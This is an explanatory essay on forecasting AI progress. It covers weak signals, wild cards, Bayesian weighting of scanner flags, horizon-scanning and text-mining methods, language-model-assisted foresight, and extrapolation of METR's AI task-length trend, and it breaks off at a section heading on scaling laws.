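# Weak signals, adjacent industries and unlikely high-impact events in forecasting AI

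## The three inputs and how a faint sign is weighed

Governments, companies and researchers try to anticipate artificial intelligence (AI) because laws, factories and safeguards take years to prepare. Most start with trend extrapolation. They take a quantity measured for years, such as the computing power used to train the largest AI models, and assume it will keep growing at its past rate. This works as long as the trend continues, but it offers little help with a method that only a handful of researchers are using or an event that breaks the trend.

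Besides trends, forecasters can use three other inputs, which are weak signals, adjacent industries and wild cards. All three are harder to measure than a trend, and people who study the future disagree about how much attention they deserve. Part of the disagreement is about how far one faint sign should move a belief, which is a fairly simple question of probability.

### What the three inputs are

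A weak signal is an early, ambiguous sign of a change that may become important. One example in AI is the idea of having a language model look up documents before it answers. *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced this idea through research papers on large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. In 2019 its share of those papers was 3% of its 2023 level. By 2024 it was almost three times the 2023 level, although for 2024 the researchers counted papers that cited the early work, because ideas often change names as they spread.

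An adjacent industry is an industry or research field outside AI that supplies AI developers, provides methods they use, or faces the same problems before they do. Makers of graphics chips for video games are a familiar example. Their chips happened to suit the arithmetic of neural networks, and AI developers came to depend on them.

A wild card is an event that people judge unlikely but that would have large effects. One example is a blockade of Taiwan that cut off the supply of the most advanced AI chips.

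"Weak signal" has caused the most confusion of the three terms. Strategy scholars took it up in the 1970s, after an oil embargo surprised even the experts, and other fields then defined it in their own ways. *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding* (van Veen and Ortt, 2021) reviewed 152 papers and found 68 descriptions of the term, the most popular of which appeared only five times. After grouping the keywords statistically, the paper concluded that a signal is weak when it lies far from what the observer already knows and believes. The same fact can therefore be a strong signal to one person and noise to another. The paper's example is Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who dismissed the iPhone as too expensive when it launched in 2007. He knew about the launch but not about the subscription model that would make the phone affordable.

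It is also unclear what weak signals point to. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) includes this ambiguity in its definition, which says the observer does not know what kind of change the sign indicates, or how much. *Module 3*, a training guide from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, contains an example. Its sample questionnaire lists IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy!, among the signs that intelligent machines could fill a surprisingly wide range of jobs. Watson never filled those jobs, and the AI systems that later moved into office work came from a different line of research. Whether Watson was a good signal depends on how specifically one interpreted it.

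Usage of "wild card" varies too. According to Hiltunen's *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?* (2006), most writers mean a surprising event with significant consequences. UN Global Pulse's *Consult Our Foresight Glossary* defines it more loosely, as any unforeseen or uncertain factor that could disrupt a situation. The narrower sense, an unlikely event with a large effect, is more useful to a forecaster because it separates a judgement about probability from a judgement about effect. It also applies before the event, whereas an outlier is an outcome that has already happened and to which most forecasters had given a low probability.

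### Forecasts and foresight

A forecast commits its author to a probability or a date, as in "There is a 20% chance that this will happen by the end of 2028." In 2029, anyone can check whether it happened. One such forecast proves little, but a few hundred are enough to check whether events that a forecaster rates at 20% happen about a fifth of the time. Foresight produces a set of possibilities to prepare for, without committing to any of them.

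Policy Horizons Canada's *Module 1* sets out how a government team does this. The team writes down the assumptions behind current policy and sets them aside. It then searches for weak signals, maps the system it is studying, picks the changes most likely to disrupt that system, and builds several scenarios from them. Finally, it tests each of the original assumptions against every scenario, without having to estimate how likely each scenario is. A labour ministry might find, for example, that its training budget makes sense only if junior office jobs survive, and that they survive in one scenario out of four. A study takes between two and twelve months, and scanning and interviews take up about half of that time.

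The OECD's *Futures and foresight* treats foresight as a complement to forecasting, on the grounds that forecasts project the future in a straight line. That criticism is fair of trend extrapolation but less fair of forecasting in general, because a forecaster can also estimate the probability that a trend will break.

Forecasting and foresight both rely on horizon scanning, the organised search for weak signals across many sources, followed by sorting and assessment. Forecasters use it to decide whether a signal should shift a probability, while foresight teams use it to find material for scenarios. Like forecasters, foresight teams have to judge which signals deserve the effort, because they cannot build a scenario around every oddity they find.

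### How much one flag is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, determines how far evidence should move a belief. After a sign appears, the new odds that a change is coming equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the sign is to appear when a change is coming than when it is not.

Suppose that a scanner, who may be a person or a program, looks at 10,000 candidate signs, and that 1 in 100 of them precedes a real change. The scanner is good at the job. It flags 80% of the real signs and only 10% of the rest. There are 100 real signs, so it flags 80 of them. There are 9,900 others, so it flags 990 of those. That makes 1,070 flags, of which 80 are right:

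80 / (80 + 990) = 7.5%

Many people expect a much higher figure because they look at the 80% and forget that only 1 in 100 signs was real to begin with. That share is the base rate, which is how often something happens in a comparable set of cases. The flag still raises the probability from 1% to 7.5%. Without a flag, the probability falls to about 0.2%, since only 20 of the 8,930 unflagged signs are real.

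If a second, equally good scanner independently checks the 1,070 flagged signs, it flags 64 of the 80 real ones and 99 of the 990 others. About 39% of the signs flagged twice (64 of 163) are therefore real. A third independent flag would raise that figure to 84%. Each flag multiplies the odds that a sign is real by eight, because a scanner flags 80% of real signs and only 10% of the others. The odds therefore go from 1:99 to 8:99, then 64:99, then 512:99.

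The result depends heavily on the base rate. With the same scanner, a single flag is right 47% of the time if 1 candidate in 10 is real, and 0.8% of the time if 1 in 1,000 is. The base rate is usually unknown. Working it out would mean recording every candidate sign, including the dull ones, and checking years later how many were real.

The work of Zhou and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the base rate for AI research. They extracted possible research directions from papers on 25 AI topics and kept those that had started faint, grown exponentially and then risen again in 2024. Of the 125 directions that passed, two experts accepted 66 as genuine weak signals. A side analysis, in which 453 directions made up about 0.32% of the total, implies a pool of roughly 140,000. The base rate would then be 66 in 140,000, or about 1 in 2,000. This is probably too pessimistic for practical use, since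 a sensible scanner would never consider most of those 140,000 as candidates, and the definition of success was strict. Still, it suggests that assuming 1 in 100 is not too pessimistic.

### Why copied signs do not add up

The probability rises from 7.5% to 39% only if the two scanners make their mistakes independently. If the second scanner repeats whatever the first one flagged, it flags the same 80 real signs and 990 false ones, and the probability stays at 7.5%. Even partial copying removes most of the gain. If the second scanner copies the first half of the time and judges independently the other half, it confirms 72 of the real signs but also about 545 of the false ones, so a sign flagged by both is real only about 12% of the time.

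In AI news, one piece of evidence often produces many flags. For example, a laboratory posts a striking result, a newsletter reports it, and twenty analysts read the newsletter and flag the result. Even analysts who do not read each other's work tend to make the same errors if they search the same database with the same keywords. Zhou and colleagues guarded against a version of this problem by leaving survey papers out of their counts, because one survey mentions many research directions and would have made all of them look busier than they were.

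A second look is most useful when it draws on a different kind of evidence. In *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland distinguish exploratory scanning, which searches for the first signs of change, from issue-centred scanning, which follows an issue already found and looks for further signs to confirm it. In the example above, the first flag comes from exploratory scanning and the second from issue-centred scanning. If the first flag came from a research paper, then patents, job advertisements or equipment purchases would make a better second source than another paper by the same group.

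### Missed changes and false alarms

A scanner can miss a real change or raise a false alarm, warning of a change that doesn't happen. With a given method and given data, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. The table uses the same 10,000 candidates, 100 of them real, and varies how readily the scanner flags them. The rates for the strict and loose settings are invented but plausible.

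| Setting | Flags among real signs | Flags among the rest | Changes missed | False alarms | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 20 | 990 | 7.5% |
| Loose | 95% | 40% | 5 | 3,960 | 2.3% |

The best setting depends on what follows a flag. The middle setting produces about 12 false alarms for every real change. That is well worth accepting if each flag takes an analyst one day of reading. But if a flag would set off a new law or a change of factory, the decision-maker should wait for a second, independent sign. Waiting uses up lead time, the interval between the first detectable sign and the event.

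In *Weak signals in Science and Technologies*, Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues (2019) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre used software to extract more than four million terms from 2.15 million scientific publications. For each term, they calculated what share of its publications since 1996 was recent. They then removed terms with too few documents or with documents that had little in common, and removed errors by hand, which left 256 weak signals. They acknowledged that the raw list inevitably contained false positives.

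Ten of the 256 concern neural networks. Generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images, were a good find, and their entry already mentions fake photographs and videos. The list also includes long short-term memory networks, which date from 1997 and were hardly an early sign by 2019, and quaternion-valued networks, which have remained a specialist subject. It has no entry for language models or for the transformer, the 2017 network design that today's language models are based on. The method may explain these omissions. It requires a minimum number of documents, which protects against false alarms but also removes the newest ideas. "Transformer" was also an established term in electrical engineering, so decades of papers about power grids would have made it look old.

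AI systems still have this problem. Zhou and colleagues gave seven systems a topic that had matured by 2024 and asked for its early signs, using only evidence from before that year. The best system's top ten answers covered 18.5% of the signs that the experts had accepted, far below the 80% in the worked example, even though the systems knew which topic had become important and some had trained on text from after 2023. But annotators judged about half of a sample of the answers that matched nothing on the experts' list to be defensible weak signals, and the systems tested, including GPT-5.4, are older than the strongest models available now.

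### Four views

People who try to anticipate AI draw different lessons from this. Some want to scan widely and accept many false alarms in exchange for a longer lead time. Others trust measured trends, because most faint signs come to nothing and a long series of measurements is much harder to misread. A third group wants forecasters to put probabilities on unlikely events, even rough ones, so that others can compare the numbers and eventually score them. A fourth group thinks nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to rely on them, and would rather prepare for a range of events without predicting which will come.

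## The case for scanning widely for faint signs

The advice to scan widely rests on the claim that most surprises show up in vague form before they arrive. The strategy scholar Igor Ansoff (1975) made this argument in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, after the oil crisis of 1973. Most of the firms that the crisis caught unprepared had modern forecasting and planning systems, so a lack of such systems, which earlier commentators had blamed for corporate surprises, no longer explained them.

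He attributed this to planners waiting for information good enough to put into a plan. A plan needs costs, prices and dates, and by the time anyone can supply those for a new threat, the organisation may have too little time to respond. He therefore proposed that organisations respond in steps, taking cheap measures while their knowledge is vague and expensive ones only as it becomes more precise.

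### Acting in steps

He distinguished five stages of knowledge. The table applies them to an invented translation agency that faces competition from language models.

| Stage | What the organisation knows | The translation agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sense of a threat or opportunity | Some break with the past is coming | Software is getting better at handling language |
| 2. Source | Where the change will come from | Research on neural networks will probably produce it |
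| 3. Concrete threat or opportunity | What form it will take, roughly how large it will be, and when | Clients will stop paying for routine translation within a few years |
| 4. Concrete response | What to do, and at what cost | Retrain half the staff to edit machine translations |
| 5. Concrete outcome | What the response will do to profits | Editing will replace 60% of the lost income |

At the first stage an organisation can do little more than pay closer attention. The agency might ask one employee to test each new translation program, and it might work out how much of its income comes from routine jobs. Once it knows where the threat is coming from, it can become more flexible, for example by signing shorter leases and looking for clients who need other services. Direct action, such as retraining staff, has to wait until the threat is fairly concrete.

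The early steps matter because they shorten the later ones. Suppose retraining takes three years and clients leave four years after the first vague sign. An agency that does nothing for two years while it waits for a full plan will finish a year too late. If it spends those two years testing programs and new services, it might need only two more years for retraining, and finish on time. Ilmola and Kuusi (2006), in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, explain that Ansoff expected this problem to get worse because a more complex environment leaves organisations less time to react, while their own growing complexity means they need more.

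Acting in steps also makes false alarms manageable. Most take an employee no more than a day to test, and the agency spends serious money only on the few signs that keep getting stronger.

The argument's premise is its weaker part. After a surprise, almost anyone can find earlier signs of it, but that does not show that those signs stood out at the time from the many that led nowhere. The premise is also hard to test because, as Holopainen and Toivonen point out in *Weak signals*, the concept of a weak signal originally lacked an accurate definition. Without one, a researcher looking back at a surprise can count almost any earlier oddity as a sign of it.

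A yearly planning cycle doesn't suit this way of working, because a sign that appears in February may go undiscussed until autumn. In *Strategic issue management*, Ansoff (1980) therefore described a system for responding to signs in "real time", with one version for strong signals and another for weak ones. He also proposed criteria for choosing between these versions and ordinary periodic planning.

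### How organisations lose the signs they collect

A sign can reach an organisation without anyone acting on it. In his later work, Ansoff described three filters that a sign has to pass, which Ilmola and Kuusi set out in order.

The surveillance filter consists of the sources and methods an organisation uses to gather information. A bank whose analysts read only the financial press will not notice a result from a computer science conference. The mentality filter comes next and consists of what managers already believe about their business. They may read about the result and dismiss it because it does not fit those beliefs, much as Steve Ballmer dismissed the iPhone. In the last, the power filter, managers who would lose importance if the change were real tend to neglect or delay the information. The head of a call centre with 2,000 employees, for instance, has little reason to tell the board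 that a chatbot could answer half the calls.

A sign has to pass all three filters, so the losses multiply. If each filter lets through half of the useful signs that reach it, only one in eight influences a decision. This limits what wider scanning can achieve by itself. Even perfect surveillance would raise the share only to one in four, and the organisation would still lose the rest to disbelief and office politics.

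People below management often have to get new technologies past the mentality and power filters. Ilmola and Kuusi draw on work by Debackere and Rappa, who suggested that a new technological paradigm typically emerges in two phases. In the "bootlegging" phase, a few enthusiasts pursue the idea without their managers' full knowledge, face harsh criticism from peers and struggle to get funding. Then opinion shifts fairly quickly, the rest of the field joins in, and the firms that tolerated the enthusiasts have the strongest position. Neural network research went through a long bootlegging phase before the 2010s. Experts' scorn is therefore poor evidence against an idea, although many scorned ideas are in fact bad.

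Ilmola and Kuusi also looked for ways to open the filters. They distinguished a filter's width, the variety of signs it lets in, from its depth, how thoroughly people reason about each sign. They expected an open question to increase width and several rounds of argument to increase depth. They thought group discussion would deepen the reasoning but narrow the range of signs, because people who talk together settle on a shared view. In spring 2004, they tested this at a global energy company that was looking for new ways to grow. Employees submitted observations anonymously through a website, then each rated 40 randomly chosen ones for relevance to the company's future. The researchers concluded that the aim of a scan and the method of collecting signs both strongly affect the results.

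Ilmola-Sheppard and Kuusi later changed the filter settings in three more case studies, though they describe this testing as preliminary. The practical lesson is to collect signs from people separately before they discuss them as a group, because the odder signs may never reach the list if the meeting comes first.

### A design for a permanent forecasting system

In the late 2000s, two offices of the US Department of Defense worried that an enemy might surprise them with technology from outside the military. They asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, how to build a system for forecasting disruptive technologies. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes the council's design and argues that technology forecasting is valuable more for reducing surprises than for predicting the future accurately.

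They told forecasters to look at the tail of the probability distribution, which contains the technologies that seem unlikely to emerge. All forecasting methods depend to some degree on historical data, which favours gradual improvements of existing technology. People usually ignore developments in the tail, so the potential for surprise lies there.

A little arithmetic supports this advice. Suppose that the tail contains 200 possible developments, each with a 1% chance of happening within ten years. Anyone who dismisses a particular one will be right 99 times out of 100. But if the developments are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is 87%:

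1 − 0.99^200 = 0.87

A forecaster who ignores the whole tail will therefore probably miss something. The calculation doesn't show which of the 200 it will be, and most of the work of scanning goes into finding that out.

The committee wanted to use both crowds and experts because they fail in different ways. Experts are typically better than novices at judging how important a new signal is. However, the National Research Council cites research suggesting that they are not necessarily better than a crowd at forecasting, and their narrow knowledge can keep them from seeing solutions in neighbouring fields. Forecasters also tend to consult established experts and overlook the young researchers and entrepreneurs who produce much of the new technology. In the proposed system, crowds would supply ideas and experts would refine them before returning the results to the crowd for another round.

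An open system attracts a lot of noise, and the committee listed several ways to reduce it. The operators could admit only people they had screened. They could also let everyone in and then filter contributions by reputation, expertise and credentials, or appoint expert moderators from their staff or the users. Screening works best when a forecast needs a particular group, such as young European researchers in quantum computing, but it loses some of the variety that a crowd is meant to provide.

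Filtering by reputation has a similar drawback. Judging sources by how often others cite them can perpetuate conventional wisdom, and many sources can agree and still be wrong, as with sightings of the Loch Ness monster. The committee relayed a warning from Jeff Jonas, a data scientist at IBM, against discarding poor-quality data, since a change in the quality of information may itself be a sign of disruption.

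Noise also comes from the data. Checking every pair in a set of a million items for a connection takes about a trillion calculations, and checking every group of three takes about a million times as many. Such a search would also turn up many coincidences. The committee therefore wanted operators to decide which data mattered before they collected any.

The system was meant to run permanently, because a one-off forecast misses every sign that appears after it is published. It would also keep its old forecasts so that anyone could check which methods had worked. This part of the design is still sound, because without such records nobody can work out how often signs turn out to be real.

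Keeping a forecasting system running is harder than designing one. The magazine *Popular Science* ran a market in technology predictions that had more than 37,000 users at its peak, but it lasted only from June 2007 to May 2009. The Pentagon offices had already paid for a forecasting system called X2, but it had not yet produced enough data for the committee to analyse. The 2010 design was therefore a reasoned proposal with little evidence about how well such systems detect anything.

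### One scan from collection to shortlist

In one such scan, the UN Environment Programme and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, spent 18 months looking for early signs of change that could affect the environment and human wellbeing.

The organisers sent 6,000 invitations across age groups and six world regions. Between May and July 2023, 790 people from 132 countries replied. Each could submit up to three signs, with evidence and a short justification. The form had open text fields instead of a list of categories, because categories would have steered people towards familiar topics. The organisers also kept the answers anonymous to reduce pressure to conform. Respondents submitted 1,200 entries.

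Three teams of analysts then sorted the entries independently. Their agreement reached 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The analysts grouped the entries into 29 clusters. To find gaps and hidden connections, 42 specialists examined the clusters against four contrasting scenarios for 2050. This stage ended with 280 candidate signals.

In the next round, 512 of the original respondents rated each candidate's likelihood on a seven-point scale and its impact on a three-point scale, and gave it a time horizon. A candidate could reach the shortlist if it ranked in the top quarter for impact and the top half for likelihood, or if at least five respondents marked it as a wild card. A panel of experts then chose the final 20, aiming for a balance of subjects and regions.

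Finally, 24 members of the panel examined how the 20 signals affect one another. They scored all 380 ordered pairs from −3 (one signal strongly holds back the other) to +3 (one strongly promotes the other). They also counted indirect effects by multiplying scores along a chain. If A promotes B by 2 and B promotes C by 3, A receives 6 points for its indirect effect on C, before rescaling. Policy decisions that ignore scientific evidence had the most influence on the other signals. AI's effect on human agency (people's control over their own choices) was among the signals that depended most on others.

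The early stages of this scan closely follow Ilmola and Kuusi's advice, with open questions, anonymous answers and discussion only afterwards. The selection rule is harder to defend because it requires a likelihood in the top half, which removes most of the unlikely events that the National Research Council wanted forecasters to look at. The wild card route partly makes up for this, since it takes only five votes, or about 1% of the respondents, but a sign that only one or two people understood would still have dropped out.

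The final list is therefore familiar. It includes growing resistance to antibiotics, which the World Health Organization had named among the top ten global health threats in 2021, and fossil fuel subsidies, which reached a record $7 trillion in 2022. The other AI entry is the spread of military robots and AI. Respondents sent in their signs half a year after the release of ChatGPT, when concern about AI was already front-page news. A government deciding which line of AI research to watch would have learned little from either entry. A long list of submissions may well contain signs that specific, but averaging the opinions of several hundred people tends to remove them.

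### Finding faint terms by counting

Text mining avoids the vote by counting how often terms appear in a large collection of documents and looking for those that are still rare but growing fast. The National Research Council used semipermeable membranes to illustrate why counts are useful. A single writer who calls them important provides almost no information, but a forecaster can measure a rise from 1,750 to 2,000 such writers in a year, in a community of 20,000 experts.

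The engineer Janghyeok Yoon turned this idea into a widely used method in 2012, and tried it on news articles about solar cells. The program first divides the documents by year and extracts the terms, merging plurals and spelling variants. For each term it then counts the mentions and, separately, the documents that contain the term at least once. From these counts it calculates two measures for term i in year j:

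Visibility: DoV(i, j) = TF(i, j) / NN(j) × [1 − tw × (n − j)]

Diffusion: DoD(i, j) = DF(i, j) / NN(j) × [1 − tw × (n − j)]

TF is the number of mentions, DF is the number of documents containing the term, and NN is the total number of documents that year. Dividing by NN prevents a term from appearing to grow merely because people published more. The part in square brackets gives recent years more weight, where n is the number of years and tw is a constant that Yoon set at 0.05. Over five years, the weights are 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.

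Take an invented collection with 1,000 articles a year and three AI terms:

| Term | Count | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Weighted growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | Mentions | 900 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,100 | 11% |
| | Articles | 400 | 410 | 420 | 430 | 440 | 8% |
| AI agent | Mentions | 10 | 16 | 26 | 42 | 68 | 71% |
| | Articles | 6 | 10 | 15 | 24 | 38 | 68% |
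| Neuromorphic chip | Mentions | 10 | 17 | 27 | 45 | 70 | 72% |
| | Articles | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 11% |

The program calculates the growth rate for mentions of "AI agent" from the term's visibility, which is 10/1,000 × 0.80 = 0.008 in the first year and 68/1,000 × 1 = 0.068 in the fifth. Visibility grew by a factor of 8.5 in four yearly steps, and the fourth root of 8.5 is 1.71, so it grew by an average of 71% a year.

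The program then sorts the terms by average frequency and growth, once for mentions and once for articles. The cutoffs usually depend on the whole vocabulary, for example on the median term. Suppose a term here counts as rare if it has fewer than 100 mentions and fewer than 50 articles a year, and as fast-growing if it grows by more than 30%. "Deep learning" is common and grows slowly, so it is an established topic. "AI agent" is rare and grows fast on both measures, so it is a weak signal.

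"Neuromorphic chip", a term for hardware modelled on the brain, shows why the method counts both mentions and articles. Its mentions grow even faster than those of "AI agent", but the number of articles using it hardly changes. By the fifth year, each of those articles uses the term about 12 times. This suggests a small group writing at length about its own work, while "AI agent" has spread to new writers.

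The formulas can overstate growth. The weighting adds almost 6% a year to every term's growth rate, so a term with flat counts appears to grow. Because average growth depends only on the first and last years, one busy final year can make a term look promising. The problem is worst with very small numbers. A term that goes from one mention to three has a weighted growth rate of 39%, which is enough to pass the test.

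The usual remedy is a minimum count, which delays detection. If the program required at least 20 mentions in the latest year, it would first flag "AI agent" in year 3. With a minimum of 50, it would not do so until year 5. Either way, someone still has to read the articles to tell a promising idea from a fashionable word.

### What the counts miss

Word counts can mislead because researchers often rename ideas. They worked on neural networks with many layers for years before "deep learning" became the usual name. A program that counted only the new name would have dated the idea too late, and one that counted "neural network" would have found an old term with an unremarkable growth rate. *BackTrend* allowed for renaming by following citations as well as words.

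The choice of documents creates further gaps. Most online databases are in English. The National Research Council regarded this as a source of bias, and it matters for AI because Chinese laboratories do so much of the work. Patents cover more of industry, but the report estimates that companies use less than 2% of the patents they file. Patent offices are also so slow that a company can become very successful before it receives its patent.

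A more serious gap is work that nobody publishes. An AI company that finds a better training method has commercial reasons to keep it secret, and a military project may have legal ones. Even a well-designed program then has no words to count. The committee suggested proxies, meaning other data that change along with the hidden quantity. If a supplier will not reveal the price of a raw material, for example, a forecaster can track the inputs needed to make it. For a secret AI project, job advertisements, chip orders and electricity contracts could serve as proxies.

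A lack of publications can also be a signal. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Flyorov noticed the gap because he knew the field and expected more papers, whereas a program that ranks terms by growth would have dropped fission from its list.

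### What language models add

In the National Research Council's system, computers would collect data and do the statistics, while people would recognise patterns and interpret language. Language models can now do some of the work given to people. They can summarise a report in any major language and recognise when two names refer to the same idea, which a word count cannot do.

*AI in Strategic Foresight*, a joint report by the OECD and the World Economic Forum, draws on a survey of 167 practitioners, most of whom use AI to scan for signals, analyse large sets of data or help develop scenarios. Many reported saving significant time, but the World Economic Forum notes that many were also concerned about the quality and trustworthiness of the results. *Outsmarting uncertainty*, from Queensland University of Technology in Australia, estimates that AI could cut costs by 60% and cites a government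 pilot project. Savings in time and money don't measure whether a team finds more real signs.

A comparison at Siemens Professional Education, a training unit of the German engineering company, comes closer to answering that question. The unit regularly searches for trends that might affect its business. People did all the work in 2023 but had help from generative AI by 2025. Researchers compared the two rounds using records of working hours, documents, interviews and group discussions.

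| | 2023, without AI | 2025, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| External reports analysed | 3 | 16 |
| Trends on the long list | 73 | 87 |
| Hours to draft a trend profile | about 3.5 | about 1.25 |
| Initiatives given priority | 4 | 8 |

Routine work in the scanning and analysis stages fell by about half, but the whole process took as long as before because it follows the company's yearly planning calendar. Spending on outside advice and software rose moderately. Staff rated the AI's usefulness at 4.2 out of 5 for scanning but only 1.9 for deciding what the search should cover, which they did without it. They felt less likely to overlook something important but found it harder to set priorities, because with more options everything began to look relevant.

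The table shows a clear gain in breadth, but it compares one unit in two different years, so it cannot prove that AI caused all of the gain. The unit analysed more than five times as many reports but ended up with only 19% more trends, presumably because published trend reports cover many of the same trends.

The AI also read only sources that staff had chosen, partly for the publisher's credibility, and a trend needed two independent sources to enter the long list. These rules sensibly protect against errors and copied signs, but a trend that two reputable publishers have already described is no longer very faint. The comparison therefore shows that AI helps people digest known trends, but leaves open whether it can find signs that nobody has written up yet. Participants described the AI as recombining existing knowledge more than producing anything radically new.

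*Revisiting Ansoff's weak signal theory* (Venugopal, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, examined whether software helps people detect weak signals. It combined interviews of foresight experts with two case studies, one of a business school planning for 2035 and one involving students. The software in the case studies searched academic papers, websites, news and Twitter, and grouped words that tend to occur together into topics. It did not seem to help experts, who already knew much of what the output contained, but novices got more out of it. The software was much simpler than a current language model, so the result for experts may already be out of date.

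Venugopal also found that Ansoff's filters remained when people used machines, and that the machines even seemed to amplify them. This finding is more likely to last, because people still choose the sources, write the instructions and decide which results to take seriously. A manager who thinks a subject is irrelevant will probably not ask about it, and a faster machine will then return more material on the subjects the manager already cares about.

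Language models may also make different organisations' scans more alike. If fifty ministries ask the same model to read the same reports, they will tend to flag the same signs and overlook the same gaps, so their agreement will add little evidence. One remedy is to give part of the work to people or models with different sources and no preset list of themes. That would bring back some of the noise, which would take more hours to check.

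## The case for trusting measured trends over faint signs

People who trust measured trends think AI forecasters can mostly do without faint signs. AI progress depends on things companies can count, such as computing power, training data and test scores, and many of these have grown at fairly steady rates for years, as have spending and electricity use. When one method stalls, money and researchers move to another, so the overall trend can continue, and a forecaster can extend it without predicting individual inventions or which method will win. In one tournament, simple trend rules beat individual forecasters.

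On this view, many surprises were steady trends that people overlooked or declined to believe. The title of Hiltunen's 2006 paper on wild cards raises the possibility that such an event is sometimes "just our blindness to gradual change". Steady doubling is easy to overlook because most of the growth comes late. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, and half of that is added in the last year. People who look only at its size see little for most of the decade and then think something sudden has happened.

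Some surprises do not fit this description. The 1973 oil embargo was a political decision, and extending a chart of oil production would not have predicted it. A useful test is to take a chart that existed a year before the event, extend it at its past rate, and see whether the result comes close to what happened. If it does, the event was not a wild card for anyone who had the chart.

### Extending a line on a logarithmic scale

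Trend followers usually draw their charts on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals then forms a straight line, which is easy to extend. If it starts at H₀ and doubles every T months, its value after t months is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Suppose that AI models can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this task length doubles every six months. It would double six times in three years, so the forecast is 2^6, or 64 hours. The table shows how the result changes if the estimated doubling time is off by a third.

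| True doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours | 2 years |
| 6 months (as forecast) | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours | 3 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours | 23 hours | 4 years |

The milestone's forecast date moves by a year in either direction, which many planners could accept. The forecast level after three years is much less reliable. If the level doubles every four months instead of every six, it doubles nine times in three years rather than six, so the forecast is too low by a factor of eight. Trend extrapolation is therefore better for roughly dating a milestone than for predicting the level on a distant date.

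An error of a third in a doubling time is realistic. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) puts the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete at about 210 days historically but 135 days in 2025.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

Those figures come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and its series is the main current example of a measured trend in AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI model then makes six attempts at each one, and METR fits a curve to the results:

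Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs to complete the task, and b determines how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model itself works.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. Those two points imply that b is about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

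*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a time horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026. In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by then the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. An increase from 2 seconds to 40 hours, a working week, is about 16 doublings.

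To test how well extending the trend line works, suppose a forecaster had started from GPT-5 in August 2025 and used the line to predict what the best model could do in November 2026, about fifteen and a half months later.

| Doubling time | Where it came from | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's fit to models since 2019 | 11 hours |
| 135 days | Models released in 2025 | 26 hours |
| 4 months | A possible speed-up in 2024 | 33 hours |

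The outcome was about 40 hours, but the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. All three forecasts got the direction right, and even the lowest would have sounded bold to most people in 2025. But the seven-month figure, the headline result of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), produced a forecast almost four times too low. The four-month figure did much better, though it was a faint sign within the measured trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentioned it only as a possibility, and according to *METR Time Horizons*, just six data points supported it.

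Other signs of a speed-up misled people. Ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, based on companies greatly expanding one kind of training. Such progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, so someone who had ignored the arguments and extended the measured trend would have been closer.

The slope of METR's line is also more reliable than its height. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimates every human time by the same proportion, the whole line moves up but its slope stays the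 same. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had introduced one by hiring more skilled people for the harder tasks.

Doublings of the time horizon are not all equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Some of the changes in speed along METR's trend line may come from using task length as the measure.

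### What happened to the scaling laws

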